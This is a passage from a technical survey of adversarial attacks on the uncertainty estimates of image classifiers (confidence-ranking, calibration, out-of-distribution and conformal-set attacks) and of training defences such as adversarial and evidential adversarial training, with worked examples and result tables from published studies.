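An attacker can also harm an uncertainty-aware system without changing any of its predicted labels. Selective prediction protects users only because a classifier's mistakes on ordinary inputs tend to come with more uncertainty than its correct answers. An attacker can lower the uncertainty of an existing mistake so that the system accepts it, or raise the uncertainty of a correct answer so that the system abstains. An out-of-distribution input has no correct label, so lowering its uncertainty is enough to get a meaningless answer accepted.

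These attacks need smaller perturbations than attacks that change a label. A misclassified input is already on the wrong side of the class boundary, so the attacker can move it into the uncertainty gap without passing through the high entropy at the boundary. Changing which of two answers has the higher confidence takes an even smaller perturbation. Suppose a two-class network is 75% confident in a correct answer on one input and 70% confident in a wrong answer on another. The logit margins are 1.10 and 0.85, so lowering the first and raising the second by 0.13 each makes the network more confident in the wrong answer. Flipping the label of the correct answer would require lowering its margin by 1.10.

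### Five predictions with the same labels

In this invented example, the attacker changes the confidence of five predictions but none of the labels.

| Image | Predicted label | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| B | Right | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| C | Right | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| D | Wrong | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| E | Wrong | 0.60 | 0.90 |

The system answers when its confidence is at least 0.80. Before the attack, it answers A, B and C and makes no errors. After the attack, it answers A, D and E, and two of those answers are wrong. The share of images it answers (60%), its accuracy over all five images (60%) and its average confidence (0.80) are unchanged, so an operator who tracked only those figures would not notice the attack.

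Moving the threshold doesn't help, because the two most confident answers are now both wrong. Any threshold low enough to let through a correct answer also lets through those two wrong ones.

A risk-coverage curve shows the damage at every threshold. It plots the error rate among accepted answers against the share of inputs that the system accepts, and the area under it is the average of those error rates. For the five images, the error rates before the attack are 0%, 0%, 0%, 25% and 40% as the system accepts one to five answers, an average of 13%. After the attack, they are 100%, 100%, 67%, 50% and 40%, an average of 71%.

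### ACE: reversing the ranking

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, built an attack that does this to real classifiers. They called it ACE, for "attack on confidence estimation". With κ(x) as the model's confidence in its predicted label, the attack takes one step:

x̃ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ κ) if the label is right, and x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ κ) if it is wrong

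If the step changes the predicted label, the attacker halves ε and tries again, up to 15 times in the experiments. If every attempt changes the label, the attacker leaves the image unchanged. Accuracy therefore can't change, and the average step is smaller than the nominal budget.

The white-box attack uses the gradient of the target itself, while the black-box attack uses the gradient of an ensemble of ten ResNet-50 networks and queries the target only for its predicted labels. The table gives the average error rate over all levels of coverage, in per cent, for two of the five ImageNet classifiers that Galil and El-Yaniv tested. The last two rows, calculated from each network's accuracy, show the error rates that a random ranking and a complete reversal would give.

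| Attack | Budget ε | EfficientNetB0 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Black-box | 0.0005 | 7.9 | 14.2 |
| Black-box | 0.005 | 18.5 | 43.7 |
| Black-box | 0.05 | 30.1 | 45.7 |
| White-box | 0.0005 | 29.2 | 26.9 |
| White-box | 0.005 | 55.3 | 55.5 |
| Random ranking | | 22.3 | 24.0 |
| Complete reversal | | 55.8 | 58.2 |

The white-box attack with a budget of 0.005 almost completely reversed EfficientNetB0's confidence ranking. The network still classified 77.7% of the images correctly, but almost all of the most confident 20% of its answers were wrong. The black-box attack did much more damage to ResNet-50 than to EfficientNetB0, probably because the attacker's ten networks had the same design as ResNet-50.

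At the smallest budgets, an attacker who has to submit ordinary image files would do less damage than the white-box rows suggest, because saving the file rounds each pixel to a whole brightness level. On the usual 0-to-255 scale, a budget of 0.0005 is about an eighth of a level, so rounding would erase the change. A budget of 0.005 is 1.3 levels, but after the halving the average white-box step was only about half that.

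The attacker also needs the true label of every image to know which answers are wrong. Galil and El-Yaniv call this a weakness for large-scale attacks and suggest using another accurate model's predictions in place of the true labels. The attacker would then push an image in the wrong direction only where that model was mistaken, so a model with 95% accuracy would misdirect the attack on at most 5% of the images.

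Some attackers manipulate a model's confidence without regard to whether its predictions are correct. Galil and El-Yaniv describe a lender that grants loans only when its model is very confident that the applicant will repay. Someone who wants to bankrupt the lender could raise the model's confidence in every approval and lower its confidence in every refusal. Accuracy would not drop, so the lender could not detect the attack by monitoring it.

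#### Ensembles, dropout and a trained reject option

Ensembles resisted ACE better than single networks, but mostly at very small budgets. With white-box access and a budget of 0.0005, the average error rate was 26.9% for one ResNet-50, 15.5% for an ensemble of five and 13.4% for an ensemble of ten. At a budget of 0.005, the rates were 55.5%, 52.3% and 51.1%, all far worse than a random ranking would give.

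Galil and El-Yaniv found that attacks on Monte Carlo dropout worked better when they targeted the softmax confidence from a single pass without dropout than when they targeted the uncertainty score itself. They tested MobileNetV2, a compact image classifier, which abstained according to its predictive entropy over 30 dropout passes. With a budget of 0.005, attacking that entropy directly raised the average error rate from 9.4% to 58.8%, while attacking softmax confidence raised it to 62.3%. The softmax attack also did better when the system measured epistemic uncertainty by the variance between passes (62.4%, compared with 45.3% for the direct attack). Galil and El-Yaniv suspect that softmax confidence lets the attacker influence the distance to the class boundary more directly. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know which uncertainty score the system uses.

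SelectiveNet has a separate output that learns during training which inputs to reject. On CIFAR-10, a SelectiveNet built on VGG16 accepted 77.8% of the images and got 0.67% of those wrong. The ACE attack raised that error rate to 8.29% by getting practically all of the network's mistakes past the reject option. The network misclassifies 6.46% of all the images, so if it accepted 77.8% of them, including every mistake, the error rate among accepted images would be 8.30%.

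### Lowering uncertainty without the true labels

An attacker who only wants the model to look certain doesn't need to know which answers are right. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* calls this an overconfidence attack, and calls the opposite, which makes every answer look doubtful, an underconfidence attack. Both have the form

minimise γ · U(x + δ) over all allowed δ

where U is the uncertainty, and γ is 1 for an overconfidence attack and −1 for an underconfidence one. The 2023 study tested only overconfidence attacks. Neither form requires the label to stay the same, but in the tests on ordinary images, lowering the uncertainty in this way did not reduce accuracy.

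The most effective version, the stabilising attack, doesn't minimise U directly. It takes the class c that the model already predicts and minimises

−ln p̄(c | x + δ)

where p̄ is the average prediction over several dropout passes or ensemble members. Pushing this average towards 100% for one class lowers both kinds of uncertainty. Minimising the variance between predictions worked less well, because predictions can agree with each other and still be spread over several classes.

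The tests used CIFAR-10, budgets from 1/255 to 8/255 and 150 steps of PGD. At 8/255, the attacks reduced the variance of a five-network ensemble to around 10⁻⁶. The variance of networks trained with dropout started at a similar level but fell only to around 10⁻⁴. The study concludes that ensembles were the least robust method it tested. Galil and El-Yaniv's results don't contradict this, since they found ensembles more resistant than single networks, not than dropout. The attacker can also see all five members of an ensemble but can't predict which units a dropout network will drop on each pass, the obstacle that Carlini and Wagner met in 2017.

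An attack that lowers the uncertainty on every image can still leave wrong answers ranked as more uncertain than correct ones. If it raises confidence from 95% to 99.9% on correct answers and from 70% to 99% on wrong ones, a system with a fixed threshold of 90% accepts all the mistakes. A system that always rejects its least confident tenth would still catch many of them. For ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the study reports how far the uncertainty fell but not how well it still separated correct answers from wrong ones, so the effect on a threshold that adjusts to the new confidence levels is unknown.

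#### Segmentation

A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel, for example to outline a tumour in a scan, and can also produce a map of its uncertainty. A doctor might use the map to decide which parts of the outline to check. The 2023 study attacked a segmentation network that had dropout added after training. It used images from PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs, and a perturbation budget of 2/255.

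Minimising the variance lowered the overall uncertainty but left much of it along the edges of objects, where some uncertainty is hard to avoid because the label changes from one pixel to the next. A second attack removed the edges by pushing every pixel towards the most common class, usually the background, and this lowered uncertainty across the whole picture.

That attack does change labels, since the outlined object disappears. In a medical scan, it could produce an empty outline with no sign of uncertainty. Pushing the pixels towards a wrong class instead changed much of the outline but did not lower the uncertainty as much. The study illustrates these results with two photographs and gives no averages, so it shows that the attack is possible but not how often it works.

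### Calibration attacks

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, tested both directions with the labels held fixed. Let k be the predicted class. Their overconfidence attack minimises 1 − pₖ, and their underconfidence attack minimises

pₖ − max over j ≠ k of pⱼ

which is the gap between the two most probable classes. The attacker accepts a change only if it lowers this value and the predicted class is still k. Neither attack uses the true label.

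They also combined the two. Like ACE, the maximum miscalibration attack raises confidence on wrong answers and lowers it on right ones, so it needs the true labels. The random confidence attack picks a random target confidence for each image and moves the prediction towards it. The resulting confidences look plausible but carry almost no information.

The black-box versions use Square Attack, which tries random changes to the image and keeps those that improve the attack. It needs the model's output probabilities but no gradients. The table gives black-box results on CIFAR-100 for ResNet-50 (88.1% accuracy) and for a vision transformer, or ViT (93.5%), which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

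| Attack | ResNet-50, average confidence | ResNet-50, calibration error | ViT, average confidence | ViT, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.916 | 0.052 | 0.882 | 0.064 |
| Underconfidence | 0.465 | 0.540 | 0.404 | 0.572 |
| Overconfidence | 0.996 | 0.124 | 0.974 | 0.043 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.502 | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.616 |
| Random confidence | 0.514 | 0.558 | 0.471 | 0.549 |

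The overconfidence attack lowered the ViT's calibration error. The ViT had been underconfident, so raising its confidence brought its average confidence closer to its accuracy. If an attack raises every prediction to 100% confidence, the calibration error equals the error rate, which is small for an accurate model. A model can therefore have a low calibration error even when its confidence no longer gives users any warning of likely mistakes.

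The combined attack has a theoretical ceiling. If q is the accuracy and K the number of classes, the worst case gives every wrong answer 100% confidence and every right answer only 1/K, so the calibration error is

(1 − q) · 1 + q · (1 − 1/K) = 1 − q/K

For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 this is 0.991, well above the 0.606 that the attack reached. Obadinma and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the limited number of attack steps. Their objective is probably another reason, because it falls to zero as soon as the top two classes tie. The attack then stops, even if each class still has a probability of nearly 50%.

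Lowering confidence also took fewer queries than raising it. For ResNet-50 images with a confidence near 90%, lowering it by at least 10 points took 8.5 queries on average, while raising it to 99% took 36.5. Softmax explains part of the difference. With two classes, going from 90% to 99% requires adding 2.4 to the logit margin, while falling to 78%, the average result of the confidence-lowering attack, requires subtracting only 0.9.

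An underconfidence attack creates extra work for whoever handles the rejected cases. On a set of German traffic signs, the attack lowered ResNet-50's average confidence from 98.0% to 59.1% without changing its predicted labels. With an average that low, at least a third of the signs must have had a confidence below 90%. A car that prompted its driver to take over below that level would do so repeatedly for signs it had classified correctly.

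#### Detection and transfer

Detectors designed for ordinary adversarial examples were less effective against these attacks. On CIFAR-100, a detector that measures how far the network's internal values for an image lie from those for the training data had an AUC of 99.8% for the standard Square Attack, 90.2% for the underconfidence version and 78.1% for the overconfidence version. The AUC of another detector, which analyzes the frequencies in the image, fell from 100% to 70.5% and 52.3%. But white-box attacks on the traffic signs remained easy to detect, with AUCs of 94.8% and 99.0% for the second detector.

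Labels are guaranteed to stay fixed only on the model the attacker checks. Obadinma and colleagues built white-box underconfidence attacks on the ViT and tried them on an ensemble that averaged the ViT with ResNet-50. The ensemble's average confidence fell from 92.0% to 63.7%, but its calibration error was only 0.048. Average confidence and accuracy can't differ by more than the calibration error, so its accuracy must have been between about 59% and 69%. The attack had therefore changed many of the ensemble's labels, and an operator who monitored accuracy would have noticed the drop.

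### Making unfamiliar inputs look familiar

For an out-of-distribution input, the attacker doesn't need a true label or a check that the prediction stays the same. In *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks*, Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2022) used the model's own prediction as the target, as the stabilising attack does. At each step, their white-box attack changed the image to raise the probability of whichever class was currently most probable. This pushes the image towards the nearest class, which takes a smaller change than pushing it towards a particular one.

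The experiments used letters from NotMNIST as unfamiliar images for networks trained on MNIST digits, and SVHN house numbers for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The attacks targeted a deep ensemble and three methods that need only one network. DUQ measures the distance from an input's internal features to a central point for each class, while DUE and SNGP each put an approximate Gaussian process on top of the network. The system rejected an image when its confidence was below 90%. The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar images that it rejected, which would ideally be 100.

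| Method | Letters, no attack | Letters, ε = 0.1 | House numbers, no attack | House numbers, ε = 0.016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 44 | 26 | 53 | 43 |
| DUQ | 98 | 78 | 100 | 72 |
| DUE | 69 | 1 | 95 | 81 |
| SNGP | 80 | 17 | 90 | 2 |

After the attack, SNGP assigned at least 90% confidence to 98% of the house numbers. Zeng and colleagues also show two individual images, including a house number 4 that DUE classified as an aeroplane. With a budget of 0.031, the attack raised DUE's confidence in that label from about 50% to more than 90%. This image isn't typical, because DUE still rejected about 80% of the house numbers at that budget. No method did best in every test. DUE did best on house numbers but failed almost completely on letters. The ensemble accepted about half of the unfamiliar images even without an attack.

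Larger budgets sometimes made the attack weaker. Against the ordinary ensemble, the share of house numbers rejected fell from 53% to about 40% with a budget of 0.016, but then rose to 59% at 0.031 and 76% at 0.063. A defender who tested only the largest budget would have overestimated the ensemble's resistance. The attack probably weakened because it took a single step, which becomes less reliable as the step gets longer. Zeng and colleagues suggest instead that the best budget differs between datasets, but every change allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one, so a good attack can't get weaker as its budget grows. ACE also takes one step and had the same problem. Against MobileNetV2 with dropout variance, the indirect attack's average error rate was 62.4% with a budget of 0.005 but 44.5% with a budget of 0.05.

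The multi-step stabilising attack was effective against ensembles in a harder test. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* mixed 600 familiar images from CIFAR-10 with 900 unfamiliar ones from CIFAR-100, which resemble the training data more than house numbers do, and altered only the unfamiliar images. As the attack budget grew, the ensemble began to reject familiar images before unfamiliar ones. Feng and colleagues later found the same reversal with Bayesian networks.

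#### Dirichlet-based models

An evidential network gives the attacker another quantity to change, the total α₀ of its Dirichlet parameters, which represents the amount of evidence. If αₖ is the parameter for class k, the predicted probability of that class is

αₖ / α₀

Suppose an unfamiliar image produces parameters of (2, 1, 1). The probabilities are 50%, 25% and 25%, and the total is only 4, so a system that requires a total of at least 20 abstains. If an attacker changes the image so that the parameters become (50, 25, 25), the total is 100 and the system answers. The label, confidence and predictive entropy stay the same. Only the estimate of epistemic uncertainty changes, with the standard deviation of the first class's probability falling from 0.22 to 0.05. The network doesn't use sampling, so the attacker can compute the exact gradient of the total.

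*Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues, 2020) is a large study of attacks on such models. It found that the uncertainty estimates were not robust for any of the three tasks examined: separating right from wrong predictions, detecting adversarial examples and recognising out-of-distribution inputs.

### Enlarging conformal prediction sets

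Conformal prediction expresses uncertainty as a set of labels. Instead of answering "cat" with 70% confidence, the system might answer "cat or dog". The user chooses an error rate α, and the method guarantees that

P(true label is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds for any classifier, however badly calibrated, as long as the new inputs and a held-out calibration set are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. It holds only on average over inputs, so the prediction sets may miss the true label more often for some kinds of image than for others.

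A simple version uses 19 calibration images and an α of 10%. The classifier gives a score to the true class of each image, and the threshold is the second-lowest of these 19 scores, say 0.15. If a new image scores 0.70 for cat, 0.20 for dog, 0.06 for fox and 0.04 for horse, the prediction set contains cat and dog, whose scores are above 0.15. If the new image is exchangeable with the others, its true-class score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined order. It falls below the threshold in two of them, so the set contains the true label at least 90% of the time.

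A prediction set that includes every class always contains the correct one, but it gives the user no information. An attacker can therefore make the system useless by enlarging its prediction sets, without violating its coverage guarantee.

Bao, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*, designed an attack called OPSA to enlarge the sets. Counting the labels in a set gives no useful gradient, since the count jumps as a class crosses the threshold, so they replaced the count with a smooth version:

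M(x) = Σₖ σ( (fₖ(x) − τ) / T )

Here fₖ is the score of class k, τ is the threshold, and σ is the sigmoid function, which rises from 0 to 1. The smaller T is, the closer M comes to the true count. The attacker doesn't know τ, because it depends on the defender's choice of α, so Bao and colleagues replaced τ with f_y, the score of the true class y. The attack then maximises an approximate count of the classes that score at least as high as the true one.

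This works for any α because a set that contains the true label must also contain every class with a higher score. If 30 classes score higher than the true one, the set either has at least 31 members or omits the true label. A defender who lowers the threshold to restore the guarantee therefore gets larger sets.

With T = 1 and scores of 4, 2, 1 and 0, where the first belongs to the true class, M is 0.68. If the attack moves the scores closer together, to 2.0, 1.9, 1.8 and 1.7, M rises to 1.85 and the top label stays the same. But M keeps rising as other classes score higher than the true one, and the objective doesn't prevent this. Unlike ACE and the calibration attacks, OPSA may therefore change the predicted label and even remove the true class from the set.

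The attack needs gradients and the true label of each image. Bao and colleagues report that it produced larger sets than existing attacks did on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet.

### What each attack requires

Needing the true labels limits an attacker more than needing gradients does, since black-box versions of several of these attacks work.

| Attack | What changes | What the attacker must know | Decision harmed |
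|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | The ranking of right and wrong answers | True labels, plus the model's gradients or similar models and the target's labels | Which answers to accept |
| Overconfidence | Uncertainty falls on every attacked input | Gradients or output probabilities | Which cases to send to a person |
| Underconfidence | Confidence falls on every attacked input | Gradients or output probabilities | Whether to act without human review |
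| Maximum miscalibration | Wrong answers gain confidence and right ones lose it | True labels, plus gradients or output probabilities | Any choice that weighs risks by the stated probability |
| Out-of-distribution | Unfamiliar inputs get high confidence | Gradients | Whether an input belongs to any known class |
| Dirichlet evidence | The total evidence, even if the probabilities stay the same | Gradients | Whether the model has seen enough similar data to answer |
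| OPSA | More classes compete with the true one, and the top label may change | True labels and gradients, but not α | Which options a person can rule out |

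## Training models whose uncertainty survives an attack

An attacker can raise or lower a model's uncertainty, with or without changing the predicted label, so a defender has to decide what the model should do with an attacked image. The model could still give the right label, give any label with low confidence, or return a set of labels that includes the right one. Researchers have developed training methods or calibration steps for each of these goals.

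### Adversarial training

Adversarial training asks for the right label. It chooses the network's weights θ to solve

minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖η‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x + η; θ), y) ]

PGD approximates the inner maximum by attacking each batch of images, and an ordinary training step then lowers the loss on the attacked images. This takes a lot of computation because every attack step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network.

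Accuracy under attack has improved considerably since 2017, when the best CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained kept 46%. In *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) tested 23 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of models trained to resist attacks. The strongest of their CIFAR-10 networks, published in 2023, correctly classifies 93.3% of ordinary images but only 71.1% of those attacked at a budget of 8/255.

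#### Why it might protect uncertainty too

The objective contains no term for uncertainty. Ledda and colleagues argue that adversarial training protects it anyway. Suppose that images like x belong to class A with probability z and otherwise to class B. Let a be the probability that the network gives to A, and let β be the most by which an attacker can shift that probability. Ordinary training minimises the loss at a = z, which is perfect calibration. In adversarial training, the attacker lowers A's probability to a − β when the label is A, and lowers B's to 1 − a − β when the label is B. The loss is then

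−z ln(a − β) − (1 − z) ln(1 − a − β)

and setting its derivative to zero gives

a = z − β(2z − 1)

With z = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the network converges to 0.74 instead of 0.9, and the entropy of its prediction rises from 0.325 to 0.573 nats. An adversarially trained network should therefore be less confident than the data justify.

They conclude that an attacker who wants to make the network look certain must lower the entropy by more, because it starts higher. They also conclude that a two-class network that keeps attacked images away from the class boundary limits how uncertain an attacker can make it look, because entropy peaks at that boundary.

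The argument about the boundary is the stronger of the two. A higher starting entropy doesn't limit where an attack can end. In the example, an attacker who can shift the probability by 0.2 can raise it from 0.74 to 0.94, which is more confidence than the data justify. The formula also assumes that β is the same for every prediction. For z = 0.999 it gives a = 0.80, a drop of about 20 percentage points caused by one image in a thousand. Real attackers usually can't shift a probability as far when it is close to 1, so the formula probably overstates the effect on unambiguous images.

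The proof also assumes only two classes, training that has reached an equilibrium between attacker and defender, and unlimited data. Unlimited data removes epistemic uncertainty, so the result covers only aleatoric uncertainty. Ledda and colleagues describe their theory as a guide for research and acknowledge that its assumptions don't match real training.

#### What the tests found

Their experiments measure how far an attacker can move the entropy of each prediction. The stabilising attack from the previous section lowers it, and another attack raises it by pushing all classes towards equal probability. The difference between the two resulting entropies is the image's uncertainty span. The attacks used 150 steps of PGD on 8,000 images, with budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

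The table shows four of the 15 CIFAR-10 networks. The last three columns give accuracy minus average confidence in percentage points, so a positive number means the network is underconfident.

| Network | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | Mean span (nats) | Gap, no attack | Gap, entropy lowered | Gap, entropy raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.3% | 71.1% | 0.37 | 27 | 19 | 34 |
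| ResNet-18 | 85.7% | 52.5% | 0.34 | 39 | 29 | 44 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 93.7% | 63.9% | 0.92 | 15 | 4 | 33 |
| ResNet-50 | 87.0% | 49.3% | 0.82 | 9 | −6 | 22 |

These figures show the underconfidence that the theory predicts. The most robust network was right 93% of the time, with an average confidence of only about 66%. Its confidence stayed well below its accuracy even after an attack designed to make it look certain. Excluding one network with unreliable results, only four of the CIFAR-10 networks became overconfident under that attack, by at most 6 points. The ImageNet networks did worse, with four of the eight becoming overconfident, one of them by 28 points.

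A narrow span isn't always useful, though. The ResNet-18 has the narrowest span of the four, but attacks on its labels succeed almost half the time. Its average confidence is only about 47%, so its entropy is high whatever the attacker does. A network that gave every class 10% on every image would have a span of zero but be worthless. Ledda and colleagues found only a slight correlation between resistance to label attacks and a narrow span.

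The unreliable result is the mean span of only 0.15 nats for a network built around a differential equation. Such networks are known to mask their gradients, and the most effective attack on this one's labels used images made on another model. Ledda and colleagues therefore marked its score as doubtful. All their attacks follow gradients, so masked gradients would make any network look more robust than it is.

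The span also doesn't measure whether a network remains more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Suppose a right answer has an entropy of 0.80 nats and a wrong one 1.10. An attacker who can move each by 0.18 raises the first to 0.98 and lowers the second to 0.92, which reverses their order. ACE causes this kind of reversal, and a mean span of 0.37 is wide enough to allow it. None of the 23 networks had ordinary training, so the size of the improvement has to come from other studies.

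One such comparison concerns unfamiliar images. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, the same group had pushed the uncertainty of unfamiliar images below that of familiar ones in an undefended model. They now tested six adversarially trained networks on a mix of 8,000 CIFAR-10 images and 800 images from CIFAR-100 classes that the networks had never seen, and attacked those 800 to lower their entropy. Before the attack, entropy separated the two groups with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.84 in all six networks. At 8/255, the AUC fell to between 0.64 and 0.68 in five of them, which is poor but better than chance. It fell to 0.35 in the sixth, the WideResNet-28-10 in the table. Adversarial training had therefore prevented a complete reversal in five of the six networks. With handwritten digits as the unfamiliar images, the attack lowered each network's AUC by at most 9 points,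 but one network's AUC was only 0.60 before the attack.

### Asking for low confidence instead

*Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2020) trains a network to give low confidence on attacked images instead of the correct label, so that a threshold can reject them. ACET had done something similar for noise, and this method applies the idea to images close to real photographs.

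Half of each batch trains the network on ordinary images in the usual way. For the other half, an attack looks for the change η within the budget that gives some wrong class the highest probability. The network then learns to match a softened target. For K classes, the target probability of class k is

t(k) = λ · [k = y] + (1 − λ) / K, with λ = (1 − min(1, ‖η‖∞ / ε))^ρ

where [k = y] is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, and the loss is −Σₖ t(k) ln pₖ(x + η). An unaltered image keeps a target of 100% for its true class. A change that uses the whole budget has a target of 1/K for every class, and so would any larger change. The authors hoped that a network trained this way would carry its low confidence over to larger changes and to other measures of distance, where ordinary adversarial training often fails.

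The power ρ sets how fast the target falls as the change to the image grows. With ρ = 10 and ten classes, a change that uses a tenth of the budget gives λ = 0.35 and a target of 41% for the true class. If the budget is 8/255, the network has to lose more than half of its confidence over a change of less than one brightness level. This is close to what Gal and Smith's theorem requires of an ideal model, which has to be certain about real images and uncertain immediately around them.

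The method makes confident wrong answers harder to cause, since an attacker has to find an input on which the training failed. But it also makes abstention easy to force, because the network has learned to lose confidence when someone tampers with an image. For the road signs in the previous section, that would mean more needless requests for the driver to take over.

The objective also makes testing harder. An attack that only tries to change the label will find many low-confidence errors, which the threshold rejects, so a fair test has to maximise confidence in a wrong class. If the network's output is almost uniform all around an image, the gradient there is close to zero and gives PGD little direction. As with the Bayesian networks whose outputs had overflowed, the attack may then fail because of the gradient, even if a confident error exists further away.

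### Evidential networks under attack

An evidential network can indicate low evidence even when its class probabilities look decisive. In December 2025, Pandey, Choi and Yu showed in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* that whether it does so under attack depends on how it was trained.

#### Why wrong evidence needs a penalty

The network gives each class an amount of evidence eₖ, which is never negative, and the Dirichlet parameters are αₖ = eₖ + 1. With α₀ as their total, one common training loss is

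ln α₀ − ln α_y

which is minus the logarithm of the true class's average probability. Multiplying every parameter by the same number leaves it unchanged. If the true class comes second, parameters of (2, 1, 1) and (50, 25, 25) both cost 1.39, although the total evidence behind the same wrong answer is 1 in the first set and 97 in the second. The loss therefore teaches the network which class to favour but gives it little reason to report a shortage of evidence when it is wrong.

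Evidential methods usually add a penalty of adjustable strength on evidence for the wrong classes. Pandey and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-100 with different penalties and attacked them with FGSM. They measured uncertainty due to lack of evidence as vacuity, K/α₀, which is 1 when there is no evidence. Without the penalty, vacuity stayed low even as stronger attacks reduced accuracy. A larger penalty raised vacuity on attacked images but reduced accuracy.

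They traced the loss of accuracy to the gradient. When the network turns its outputs into evidence with an exponential, the gradient of the loss for the true class's output is

(1/α₀ − 1/α_y) · (α_y − 1)

This is zero when α_y = 1, which means the true class has no evidence. A strong penalty pushes many training images towards zero evidence for every class, and the network can no longer learn from images that reach that point, even though they are labelled. In one CIFAR-100 comparison with a strong penalty, accuracy fell to 34.3%. The calibration error was only 1.6%, because the network was unsure about nearly everything and was usually wrong.

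Their remedy is an extra term that raises the true class's output when its evidence is low. The term is weighted by vacuity, so it fades as evidence accumulates. In the same comparison, it kept accuracy at about 70%, but calibration error was 26.4%, mostly from underconfidence. It also let evidential networks learn from adversarial training, which had largely failed without it. The adversarial training test measured accuracy on FGSM images, so it doesn't show whether the networks are more uncertain about the images they still misclassify.

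FGSM is a weak attack, so the finding that an unpenalised network stays highly confident under it is convincing. The finding that vacuity rises with a penalty is less convincing, because the rise may not hold under stronger attacks. Dropout uncertainty also rose under one-step attacks in 2017, but then fell under longer ones.

#### Evidential adversarial training

In July 2026, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, combined the evidential loss with adversarial training. Their method, EV-AT, uses the loss above and the penalty on wrong evidence for ordinary images. For attacked images, it adds a term that keeps the Dirichlet parameters from moving:

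L(evidential, clean image) + w · D( ln α(x), ln α(x + η) )

D measures divergence, and w sets its weight. The training attack searches for the η that maximizes D, so it targets the evidence as a whole instead of just the label.

The logarithm matters because it depends on both the probabilities and the total evidence. An attack that changes the parameters from (2, 1, 1) to (50, 25, 25) leaves every probability the same but increases each logarithm by 3.2. Sournac and colleagues prove that if no logarithm changes by more than r, the sum of the Dirichlet parameters changes by at most a factor of exp(r) and each probability by at most a factor of exp(2r). For r = 0.1, those factors are 1.11 and 1.22. Training makes r smaller on average, but there is no guaranteed upper limit on r for a new image.

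At test time the system rejects images with high predictive entropy. Sournac and colleagues evaluate this with a variant of the risk-coverage curve that plots the share of all inputs that are both accepted and wrong. The average of that share over all levels of coverage is the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC), and lower values are better. The table gives percentages for a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 with basic data augmentation, averaged over three training runs. AutoAttack had a budget of 8/255. The last two columns, calculated from the accuracy under attack, give the AUGRC for a perfect and a random ordering of the same answers.

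| Training method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, AutoAttack | AUGRC, AutoAttack | Perfect ordering | Random ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 85.1 | 51.6 | 12.3 | 11.7 | 24.2 |
| IKL-AT (2024) | 85.0 | 56.2 | 11.3 | 9.6 | 21.9 |
| EV-AT | 88.2 | 55.4 | 10.7 | 10.0 | 22.3 |

The perfect score follows from the error rate. A model trained with plain adversarial training misclassifies 48.4% of attacked images. With a perfect ordering, the system accepts no errors until coverage reaches 51.6%, and accepted errors then rise linearly to 48.4% of all images. The perfect score is the area under that line, ½ × 0.484², or 11.7%.

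EV-AT beats plain adversarial training on every measure in the table. Sournac and colleagues didn't list the gap between each model's AUGRC and the AUGRC it would get if entropy ordered its answers perfectly. That gap is 0.6 points for plain adversarial training and 0.7 for EV-AT, so entropy separates right from wrong answers about equally well in both. EV-AT has the better AUGRC because it makes fewer errors. With other kinds of augmentation, EV-AT's ordering was sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse.

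IKL-AT, a recent method that aligns the network's ordinary outputs, is the most accurate of the three under attack, but its score is 1.7 points above perfect, so more of its errors have low entropy. Sournac and colleagues were worried about this mismatch and found it in several other methods too. Their finding qualifies the conclusion of Ledda and colleagues, because training for the right label can limit how far entropy moves and still leave a worse ordering than a less robust method would.

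Averages over all levels of coverage can hide a few very confident errors. Sournac and colleagues also measured the share of attacked images a system could answer with at most 5% of its answers wrong. For three strong earlier methods, the share was between 18% and 26%, although a perfect ordering would have allowed more than half. EV-AT could answer a larger share than all three.

Part of EV-AT's gain comes from adversarial weight perturbation, an existing technique that also disturbs the network's weights during training. In a comparison that used a different augmentation and averaged results over clean and attacked images, plain adversarial training had 67.8% accuracy and an AUGRC of 7.9 (lower is better). EV-AT without weight perturbation had 68.5% and 8.2, and plain adversarial training with it had 67.1% and 8.4. Only the combination of EV-AT and weight perturbation did clearly better,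 with 71.5% and 6.7. Aiming the training attack at the evidence seems to matter less than one might expect. When the attack was aimed at the ordinary classification loss instead, accuracy fell by 0.3 points but the AUGRC improved to 6.4.

The AutoAttack and PGD results test the uncertainty score only indirectly, because both attacks are designed to change the predicted label. Standard AutoAttack also returns the original image whenever it fails to change the label. If the comparison used that version, many of the correct predictions came from unaltered images and all the newly wrong ones from altered images, which would make correct and wrong predictions easier to tell apart. An attack that altered images in both groups, as ACE does, could produce a very different uncertainty ranking.

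### Conformal sets with a guarantee under attack

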